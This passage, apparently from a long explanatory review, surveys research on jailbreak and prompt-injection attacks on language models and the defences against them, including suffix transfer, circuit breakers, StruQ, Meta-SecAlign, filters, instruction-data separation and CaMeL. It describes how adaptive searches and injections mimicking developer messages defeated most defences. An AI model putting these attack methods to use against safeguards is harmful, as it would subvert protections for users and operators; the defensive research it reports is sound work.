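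To find out what successful suffixes have in common, the researchers used the refusal direction, which is the average internal vector for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Adding it to a model's internal vectors makes the model refuse, while removing it makes refusals less likely. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), and a suffix moves a prompt's vector from (5, 1) to (2, 3). The suffix pushes the vector 3 units away from refusal and 2 units sideways.

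Ball, Hasrati and colleagues built 10,000 suffixes on each of four small models and tried them on other prompts. A larger push away from refusal predicted success on all four models. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were about 3.6 times as high on Llama 3.2 and about 35 times as high on Llama 2. The sideways shift had a smaller and less consistent effect, and similarity in meaning between the original prompt and the new one explained very little.

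The push also predicted which Llama suffixes would work on Qwen. Too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama to show a pattern. Measuring the push requires access to the target model's internal vectors, which a developer has for its own model but an outsider doesn't have for a hosted one.

Attacks written by people also transfer better from robust models to vulnerable ones than the other way around. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took 2,679 successful prompt injections from a public competition and reran them on 15 models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

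Dziemian and colleagues think an attack that gets past strong safety training has to exploit a more fundamental weakness in instruction following, and that most models share such weaknesses. An attack on a weaker model can rely on something simpler. Participants could also adapt attacks that worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

Chance also affects whether an attack works, since some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A transfer rate should be compared with that repeat rate, not 100%.

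### Which changes between versions break transfer

A new version of a model can differ from the old one in its training data, training method, size, tokenizer or architecture, or in the classifiers around it. Any of these changes could stop an unchanged attack from working, but researchers have tested some of them far more directly than others.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared models that started from identical parts and differed in one step of training. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested whether a suffix built to make one model answer in German also worked on related models. Refusal training shouldn't interfere with this harmless goal, so the test comes closer to measuring transfer alone.

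| Change | Attack | Result on the original model | Result on the changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | Image | About 87.5% | 40% to 60% |
| Three passes through the same data instead of one | Image | About 87.5% | About 40% |
| Larger model, Gemma 2 2B to 9B | German suffix | 90% | 5% |
| Larger model, Qwen3 1.7B to 4B | German suffix | 95% | 60% |
| Smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B to 1B | German suffix | 95% | 95% |
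| Older generation, Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 1.1 2B | German suffix | 90% | 65% |
| Older generation, Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen2.5 1.5B | German suffix | 95% | 95% |

For the image figures, a judging model scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. Without an attack, the scores were about 15% in the first comparison and 30% in the second. Two more passes through the same data therefore removed most of the attack's effect, although nobody had trained the model to resist it.

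Changing the number of training stages stopped the image attack completely. Some developers first train the connecting network alone and then train it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Images built on a one-stage model failed on its two-stage counterpart, and so did images built on eight closely related models. On the other closely related targets, images built on eight models worked almost as well as a direct attack.

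The German results suggest that a change of size can matter more than a change of generation. But each figure comes from only 20 prompts, so the 5% for the larger Gemma model is a single prompt. The suffixes also went from newer models to older ones, the reverse of an upgrade. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), gradient-based suffixes transferred from the older Qwen2.5 0.5B to the newer and much larger Qwen3 8B.

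Fine-tuning can be used to disrupt transfer. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that makes a small trained adjustment to a model's weights. Suffixes built on the original model no longer worked on the adjusted one. The defence had a smaller and uneven effect on transfer to other models. For suffixes built on Llama 3 8B, it reduced average success by 12.75% on open models and 4.33% on closed ones.

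In the prompt-injection competition, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because the collection included at most 369 attacks that participants had developed against the older one. Even if all of those had worked again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded about 36% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the newer version did resist more of the old attacks, but the test can't show which change was responsible.

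A new tokenizer should disrupt suffixes because it may split the same characters into different tokens, giving the model a sequence that the search never tested. Attacks in ordinary prose should depend less on how the text is split. None of these experiments changed the tokenizer alone, but some suffixes did transfer between Llama and Qwen, which use different tokenizers, so a new tokenizer probably doesn't stop every suffix.

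Image classifiers provide a clearer test of how architecture affects transfer, and attacks on them often transfer between designs. The 20 language models that Angell and colleagues compared all had the same basic design, so their results don't show how well attacks would transfer to a very different one.

An added safeguard classifier could also block a transferred attack. As with GPT-3.5, though, testers of a hosted model can't tell whether the classifier or a change in the model itself blocked the attack. Angell and colleagues recommend such classifiers because a provider can update them without retraining the model.

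All these changes protect less against an attacker who can search again on the new model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attack procedure trained against one frontier model also produced successful prompt injections against other frontier models that weren't used in its training.

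## Training changes and what happened when they were attacked again

Developers can only train a model on attacks they already have, but an attacker who searches again may find new ones. Researchers have attacked one another's defences for about a decade, so the main methods have both original results and results from a later adaptive attack.

### Training on the worst permitted change

Adversarial training makes an attack part of the training process. At each step, the attack alters a batch of images to fool the classifier as it currently stands, and the classifier then learns to label the altered images correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

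min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the formula, x is an image, represented as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the classifier's weights. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier is, and it is near zero when the classifier gives almost all its probability to the correct label. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of permitted changes. For example, S might let every pixel value move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 256. The "max" is the highest loss that any change in S can cause for that image and those weights. E averages this loss over images and labels drawn from the distribution D, and "min" means that training adjusts the weights to make the average as small as possible.

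Suppose training could produce either of two sets of weights. The first has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 3.0 after the worst permitted changes. The second has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would produce the first set, while adversarial training would produce the second, which does somewhat worse on unaltered images.

Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. Their attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random permitted change and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats. For a few images, they restarted this search from 100,000 random points. The searches ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This conjecture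 rests on experiments, so it gives weaker assurance than the certificates from randomized smoothing.

Their best network labelled 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined the method with new attacks, which left accuracy at 47%. The original claim held, but it was modest, since the network still mislabelled more than half of the attacked images.

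Adversarial training also protects only against the input changes in S, the set allowed during training. Athalye and colleagues note that training against changes limited by one measure of size gives limited robustness to changes limited by another. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defences that survive adaptive tests, but adds that it scales poorly to larger models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

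### Defences that only hid the gradient

Most image defences of the time did much worse. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which deprives the attacker of useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

If a defence rounds pixel values before classification, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's search has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change could still fool the classifier. Against such defences, Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to get the classifier's output, but replaced the step that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Against defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six of the seven defences, tested on their own,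 fell to an accuracy of 9% or less, and the seventh fell to 55%.

They also listed warning signs that a tester can check for. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so if black-box attacks succeed more often, the white-box attack is probably failing because of masking. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, so if that attack fails, the search is faulty.

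By 2020, nearly all new image defences came with an adaptive test by their own designers, compared with almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on thirteen of these defences that reduced the accuracy of each one substantially below the original claim. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering what the new defence required. All the teams agreed that the new attacks worked except one, which didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers can't automate adaptive attacks and must tune them to each defence.

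### Diverting the states behind harmful answers

Zou, who led the 2023 work on transferable suffixes, later helped develop a defence called circuit breakers. Many different prompts can draw the same harmful answer from a model, but Zou, Phan and colleagues argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) that the same internal states produce that answer whichever attack is used. If training disrupts those states, the developer shouldn't need to anticipate every attack.

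The method uses two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. If a model already refuses well, the researchers remove the harmful requests and keep only the answers, because the requests could trigger the model's refusal training and keep it out of the states they want to change.

Training compares the new model's internal vectors with those of a frozen copy of the original. Let r be the original vector for a piece of text and r′ the new one. For harmful text, the loss is max(0, cos(r, r′)), where the cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If r = (3, 4), the loss is 0.96 when r′ = (4, 3) and zero when r′ = (4, −3). For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between r and r′, which keeps the model's other abilities intact. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts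 weight to the second until the two count equally.

Zou, Phan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary refusal training and with a version of Mistral 7B that other researchers had adversarially trained against gradient-based suffix search. The table gives attack success rates, followed by a standard score for conversational ability.

| Test | Refusal training | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
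|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based suffix search | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Repeated rewording by another model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Tree search, transferred from another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests, one without an attack | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Conversational ability (higher is better) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

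The adversarially trained model resisted the attack it had trained on but did little better than the ordinary one against rewording. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because that model's training was also simpler overall. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%.

These tests included strong attacks, but the researchers took most of them from a standard collection rather than designing them to defeat circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack the defence, and that model succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests. One possible explanation is that the training diverts only the states that its example answers produce, while a search can find a harmful answer that the model reaches through other states. Zou, Phan and colleagues themselves say that the method depends on covering a well-defined set of harmful outputs.

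### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Defending against prompt injection needs a different kind of training, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. Suppose the bookshop's assistant summarises customer reviews, and one review contains an instruction to recommend a particular novel. Recommending novels is part of the assistant's job, so refusal training won't help. The assistant has to ignore the instruction because it came from a review.

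In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) combined a formatting program with a change to training. The program puts the developer's prompt and the untrusted data into separate fields, marks the fields with reserved tokens, and removes anything resembling those markers from the data. The researchers then trained a base model, one that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, on a mix of ordinary examples and examples that had an extra instruction in the data field and a correct answer that didn't follow it. They suspected that standard instruction training was a core cause of prompt injection, since it teaches a model to act on instructions wherever they appear.

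Handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on the trained models. On Llama, training cut the success rate of tree search from 97% to 9%, but that of gradient-based search only from 97% to 58%. Chen, Piet and colleagues said that StruQ was not yet fully secure. Later, the attacking model that Nasr and colleagues trained succeeded in every case they tried, mostly with text that resembled a message from the system's developer. The formatting program can't remove all such text, although it can remove the reserved markers.

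A successor called SecAlign, by a team that again included Chen and his colleague David Wagner, trains on pairs of responses. For each review with an injected instruction, one response does what the bookshop asked and the other obeys the injection. The loss is

−log σ( β·log(p_good / q_good) − β·log(p_bad / q_bad) ),

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, q is the probability that the original model gave it, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). At the start, p equals q for both responses and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the good response and halving that of the bad one lowers the loss to about 0.626. StruQ trains the model only towards the good response, whereas SecAlign also pushes it away from the bad one.

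In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that SecAlign had taught larger models to ignore whatever instruction came last, because its training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. In many applications, the last instruction is the user's own request. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 completed 59.8% of the tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% afterwards.

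The researchers fixed this by putting about half the injections at the beginning of the data. They also used the model's own earlier responses as training targets, so that it didn't have to learn another model's style. The new version completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, more than the undefended model. The researchers don't fully understand why, and other models showed no such gain.

The model also did well against static attacks. Injections succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, compared with 14.7% before training, and 0.5% of the time on another agent test, compared with 53.8%. Training had placed injections only at the beginning or end of the text, but the model also learned to resist them in other positions. When they were scattered through news articles, their success rate fell from 52.9% to zero.

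However, a gradient-based search with white-box access still succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1%. The search that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo succeeded 96% of the time. The two adaptive attacks were run on different tasks, so the gap between 47.1% and 96% may not be due to the attacks alone.

### Defences that change only the prompt

Some defences add instructions or markings to a model's input without changing its weights. They are a useful baseline for training methods, which ought to do better than a few extra lines of text.

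*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposes telling the model which text is untrusted. In the simplest version, symbols mark where a document begins and ends, and the prompt instructs the model never to obey anything between them. Another version repeats a marker throughout the document so that no part of it looks like ordinary instructions.

Google DeepMind tested a variant that inserts a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly because the markers broke up the tokens of the injected command, which made the model less likely to recognise it as a command. If so, the defence relies more on how the text is split than on the model understanding who wrote it. An attacker who can test different wordings may find one that the model still recognises as a command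 after the text is split.

Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads it last. Robust prompt optimization (RPO) is meant to stop jailbreaks. It searches for a defensive prompt that makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks. This resembles adversarial training, but RPO adjusts a short piece of text instead of the model's weights.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

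Nasr and colleagues attacked all of these except the original SecAlign. They also attacked four filters and two defences that depend on a secret. In every attack, the attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, keeps the promising inputs and uses them to propose more. They ran this loop in four ways.

Gradient-based search uses white-box access to estimate which tokens to replace. The researchers found it unreliable for text and used it only on RPO. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model whose weights change as it learns which inputs score well. This attacker had no safety training and received the methods section of each defence's paper. It made five attempts per session, in 32 sessions for each target.

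The third approach was an evolutionary search that could send up to 800 queries per scenario. One language model rewrote promising candidates, and another rated the results from 1 to 10. Finally, more than 500 people took part in a public competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions, but didn't know which defence, if any, was in place.

The table gives the main automated result for each defence. For Spotlighting, sandwiching, the filters and MELON, the figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. Without any defence, attacks on that model succeeded 30% of the time on the static test and 100% of the time under the evolutionary search. The figures marked "original" come from the papers that introduced the defences, so they use different tests.

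| Defence | What it changes | Static or original result | Adaptive attack | Adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | Evolutionary search | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | Evolutionary search | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | – | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | 3.8% on average (original) | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
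| StruQ | Training | Under 2%, handwritten attacks (original) | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 5% | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | Evolutionary search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | Evolutionary search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test | Almost no attacks missed (original) | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
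| MELON | Secret test | 0% | Evolutionary search | 89% |

Static tests would have been a poor way to rank these defences. PIGuard and MELON both stopped every fixed attack, but the search succeeded against one 71% of the time and the other 89%. Spotlighting barely improved even the static result on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues also tested Spotlighting added to Meta-SecAlign, and the attack success rate rose from 1% in the static test to 99% under search. Meta-SecAlign alone had a static rate of 5%, so most of the apparent protection came from the training.

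Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action again, the untrusted text must have prompted it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% of the time with one.

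Tramèr and colleagues had earlier concluded that testers can't automate adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues used general search methods, and their evolutionary search needed little adjustment between defences, but they still chose an attack for each defence and wrote scoring rules by hand. Against StruQ, for instance, the attacking model raised its score by exploiting the fact that a target phrase made of repetitions was easy to elicit, which revealed nothing about the defence. Someone had to notice this, and the researchers say they manually checked all the successful attacks for such errors.

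### What the human attackers added

Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, but the other two had lower success rates than the search.

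A 100% success rate here means that at least one attacker eventually succeeded. A far smaller share of individual submissions succeeded, and that share depended more on the model than on the defence. With Spotlighting in place, 43.7% of submissions succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with less than 1% on GPT-5 Mini.

On four of the six models in that challenge, the attack success rate was higher with Spotlighting than without it. The defence probably did not make the models weaker. The competition rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions, and the rates partly reflect how many of these people worked on each challenge. The rates are therefore a poor measure of how much a defence helps.

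### How much harder the defences made the attack

Nasr and colleagues tested whether determined attackers could break each defence, and deliberately didn't limit the attackers' resources. They argue that developers shouldn't call a defence secure if attackers can break it with a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. By that standard, the original claims of robustness were wrong. A shop or a bank choosing between imperfect defences also needs to know how much extra work each one creates for attackers, and the study offers only partial evidence on that.

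The number of queries before the first success is the closest available proxy for the effort an attack takes. The table shows the median for the scenarios in which the evolutionary search succeeded, and the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed for its user.

| Model | Defence | Search succeeded | Median queries | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 100% | 13 | 74% |
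| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign and PIGuard | 64% | 93 | 38% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 49% | 82 | 54% |

On Gemini, the attacker needed one more query when Spotlighting was used. Meta-SecAlign raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, so its training helped more than Spotlighting's prompt, although 37 queries is still few for an automated search. Adding PIGuard raised the median to 93 and stopped the search in about a third of scenarios. But the agent then completed little more than a third of its users' tasks, largely because PIGuard's filter also blocks harmless text. These medians understate the attacker's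 effort because they exclude scenarios in which all 800 queries failed.

The GPT-5 Mini results are some evidence against Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt-only defences add no robustness, because Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate on this model from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, sampling error probably doesn't explain a difference that large. But the search results vary considerably from run to run, and the researchers expect that more runs would raise the success rate on this model. One run isn't enough to tell whether Spotlighting stopped some attacks or only delayed them.

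The attackers also had advantages that an ordinary criminal might lack. They could see a filter's confidence score when they attacked it, and they could query the system hundreds of times without losing their account. But someone preparing a prompt injection can also make repeated attempts, by experimenting on their own copy of a product and putting only the finished text on a web page. The victim's provider may then see a single attempt.

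Static results still matter for defending against attackers who only copy known attacks. On Llama 3.3 70B, a standard injection succeeded 35% of the time before Meta-SecAlign training and 5% afterwards. That benefit lasts until someone publishes an attack that works on the new model. Filters can provide similar protection, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them as one part of a larger defence.

The researchers tested most defences separately and tried only a few combinations. They also left out systems that choose a plan before reading untrusted data, because the injections they tested couldn't change that plan in most scenarios. Their conclusion therefore applies to defences that rely on a model's judgement of untrusted text, and doesn't establish how well restrictions outside the model would work.

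### How the defenders responded

In a revised version of the Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues cite the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, say that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, and conclude that prompt injection isn't solved. They also report that a newer attack hidden in images works on a model trained with their method. Chawin Sitawarin, one of StruQ's four developers, also worked on the attack study by Nasr and colleagues and ran its evolutionary search.

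*SecOPD* (2026), a later paper from Chen and Wagner's group, tested the group's earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, against PISmith, an adaptive attack that another team had published. The attack succeeded 94.0% of the time on Qwen3.6-27B.

Its new method, SecOPD, reduced this to 9.0%. SecOPD uses on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from feedback on each token of the responses it generates. SecAlign trains the model on fixed pairs of whole responses, so its training signal is less precise. On AgentDojo, whose built-in attacks are fixed, the attack success rates were 4.7% for SecOPD and 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign. On that benchmark alone, the two methods would have seemed about equally secure.

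### Putting the search inside the training loop

Nasr and colleagues compare StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and circuit breakers to early image defences that trained models on fixed or weak attacks. They argue that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training searched for new attacks at every step, as Mądry and colleagues had proposed. Several methods from 2026 apply this idea to language models.

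*SecPO* (2026) follows the min-max formula closely. For each example in a training batch, one language model proposes several injections, and the model in training responds to all of them. A judging model picks the injection that worked best, and the training step uses it. The search then starts again on the updated model. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

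The inner search is only an approximation, as it was for images, but repeated searches on images reached nearly the same loss. With text, small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, so a search may stop finding attacks even though some remain.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a related approach on a commercial model. The team included Nasr, who led the study of the twelve defences. They trained GPT-5 Mini to rank instructions by source, so that a developer's instruction outranks a user's and both outrank text returned by a tool. The training process generated new attacks as it went. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, some of which used attacks written by people. The trained model also reached the top of an internal static test for prompt injection, but that is weaker evidence because several of the broken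 defences had done almost as well on static tests.

Other projects differ mainly in when the attacker adapts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains an attacker to produce successful injections, then trains the defending model with reinforcement learning. *CoDeL* (2026) develops the attacker and the defender together over several rounds, using tree search to find new injections. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) adapts the attacker during evaluation, training a new one against each defended model. In its harder test, the attacker has already trained on the examples used in the test.

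These tests are much more demanding than replaying old prompts, but most of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their designers' own adaptive tests. SecOPD's 9.0% has the advantage of coming from another team's attack, PISmith. But it is the result of only one attack, which was not designed with SecOPD in mind.

The strength of the search used in training also matters. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences combined with adversarial training were often less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training failed to find the remaining adversarial examples. SecPO's developers have also released the injections their search found, so that others can train on them without repeating the search. They report that this still improves security significantly at a much lower cost. Models trained this way again learn from a fixed set of attacks,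 so running a new search against them would be a good test of how much of the protection depends on continuing to search during training.

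## Keeping instructions apart from data, inside the model and around it

Training such as StruQ's teaches a model to ignore commands in a web page, but the model must still distinguish the page's text from the user's request. Standard architectures do little to help, because a token has the same embedding vector in both.

Developers usually mark the boundary between instructions and data with reserved tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that the influence of these tokens may fade over a long document because there are only a few of them, and that attackers who learn the tokens can imitate them.

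Some newer designs label each token inside the model with where it came from. Others leave the model unchanged and rely on surrounding software in which any component that reads untrusted text cannot choose actions.

### Rotating the vectors of untrusted text

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give every token two possible vectors, one for instructions and one for data. The application that uses the model labels each stretch of text. An email program, for instance, labels the user's request as instructions and every email as data. For a token in the instructions, the model looks up the usual vector e. For the same token in the data, it uses R·e, where R is a fixed rotation that splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

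(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁).

Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the token "recommend" had the vector (3, 1). The model would receive (3, 1) when a customer asks the bookshop's assistant to recommend a novel, and (−1, 3) when the word appears in a customer review. Both vectors have the same length, √10, and they are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. With four numbers, (3, 1, 2, 5) would become (−1, 3, −5, 2).

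If another token already had the vector (−1, 3), the model would confuse that token in a request with "recommend" in a review. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so an exact match is unlikely. Zverev and colleagues also cite evidence that token vectors fill only part of the available space, which leaves room for the rotated copies.

A developer can build the rotation into an existing model without adding parameters, but the model then needs some further training because its later layers have never received rotated vectors. Someone who plants an instruction in a review controls the words but not the label, so they cannot switch the rotation off by changing the wording.

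During that training, the model could have learned to undo the rotation in its first few layers. Zverev and colleagues checked for this by comparing the internal vectors of a rotated Llama 3.1 8B with those of an ordinary one trained on the same examples. The average cosine similarity started near 0, reached 0.8 at layer 8 and then fell to about 0.7, so the difference lasted through the network. On another model, they tried eight angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

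### How much the rotation helped

The researchers trained six open-weight models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 51,800 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, none of which contained an attack. For comparison, they trained the same models without the rotation but with reserved markers and a prompt explaining which text was data. Any difference should therefore come from the architecture.

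To measure separation, they inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data. A model scores well if it obeys the extra instruction when it appears in the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. The table gives this score for four of the models, followed by how often each model carried out instructions in the same tests.

| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, rotated | Instructions followed, ordinary | Instructions followed, rotated |
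|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

The change had a larger downside on the other two models. Separation improved on both, and Mistral 7B's gain of 44.1 percentage points was the largest in the study. But the share of instructions followed fell from 45.0% to 25.3% on Mistral and from 70.3% to 63.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. Zverev and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to a brittle measure. A second test, in which a judging model compares answers with those of an older GPT-3.5 model, supports this explanation, because no model's score changed by more than 3 points. Still, a model that follows fewer instructions also has fewer chances to obey an injected one.

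The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for injections in emails, web pages and similar text, and from 15.3% to 8.8% for injections in code. On a set of attacks from the StruQ study, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the results varied widely between models. The rate on these attacks fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Attacks typed by the user were harder to stop. In these tests, the developer's prompt sets a rule, such as keeping a password secret, and the application labels the user's message as data. The rotation lowered the attacks' average success rate by about 9 points on two collections and by 2.7 points on a third, and it made no difference on the fourth.

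One experiment shows that the rotation itself contributed to the model's resistance to injections. When researchers gave only the injected text its ordinary, unrotated vectors, the rotated model obeyed the injections almost twice as often.

Yet the model's remaining mistakes don't seem to come from a lack of information. A simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and nearly as well at later layers, but that model still obeyed about two in five of the StruQ attacks. A model can represent text as data and still obey it, as Pant and colleagues' argument for their inseparability theorem implied.

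These tests used only fixed attacks, and StruQ had also looked almost completely secure against fixed attacks. An attacker with white-box access could run a gradient-based search on a rotated model without special preparation, because gradients pass through a rotation as easily as through an ordinary lookup. The results therefore show that the rotation lowers the success rate of known attacks on small models, but not how well it would withstand such a search.

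### Adding a learned vector for each role

An earlier method by Wu and colleagues marks every token as part of the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, outside data or the model's own output. The model learns one vector for each of these four roles during training and adds it to the vector of every token in that role. If the vector for data were (0.5, −2), the token "recommend" in a review would change from (3, 1) to (3, 1) + (0.5, −2) = (3.5, −1). With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the four roles add 16,384 parameters to a model that has billions.

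On Llama 2 13B, role vectors cut the average success rate of four fixed injections from 49.4% with reserved markers alone to 33.7%. When the training data also included attacks, the markers alone kept the rate below 1%. But injections placed at both ends of the data, a placement the training examples didn't use, still succeeded 17.1% of the time, and role vectors reduced this to 9.7%. Scores for ordinary answers changed by less than 2 points.

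Role vectors seem to need the markers to work. In a larger set of 17 attacks on models whose training contained no attacks, role vectors lowered the average from 75% to 49% with the markers and made no difference without them.

Zverev and colleagues tested role vectors alongside their rotation and found no consistent benefit. On Llama 2 13B, nearly the same attacks that Wu and colleagues used succeeded 45.3% of the time without role vectors and 44.2% with them. The two teams trained on different versions of the same collection of examples, which might explain the disagreement, and neither ran the other's exact setup. Zverev and colleagues also found a possible reason for a weaker effect. A simple classifier could identify every token's role at the first layer, but in later layers it did little better than on an ordinary model.

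Wu and colleagues tested role vectors against an attack in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised its injections to make Llama 3 8B produce a particular word.

| Training data | Attack success without role vectors | Attack success with role vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Also examples of following a developer's instructions | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Also examples of attacks | 34.6% | 30.3% |

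The benefit shrank once the training data included attacks, and nearly a third of the injections still succeeded. GPT-4o was also not using an attack designed for this defence, so a stronger search would probably have done better.

The role vectors were almost useless against adaptive jailbreaks. At least 96% of 50 harmful requests succeeded on every model, with or without the vectors. Wu and colleagues expected this. A jailbreak comes from the user, who is entitled to give instructions, and knowing who wrote a request doesn't reveal whether it is harmful.

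### CaMeL writes the plan before anything untrusted arrives

A model that can't reliably ignore injected commands may still be safe to use if it has no way to carry them out. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A privileged model decides what to do but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which can't use any tools.

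*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a working system based on this idea. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many earlier defences. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs it.

Suppose the bookshop manager tells the assistant to send the spring catalogue to the address in Mia's latest email. The privileged model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a four-step plan, and the interpreter carries out the steps in order.

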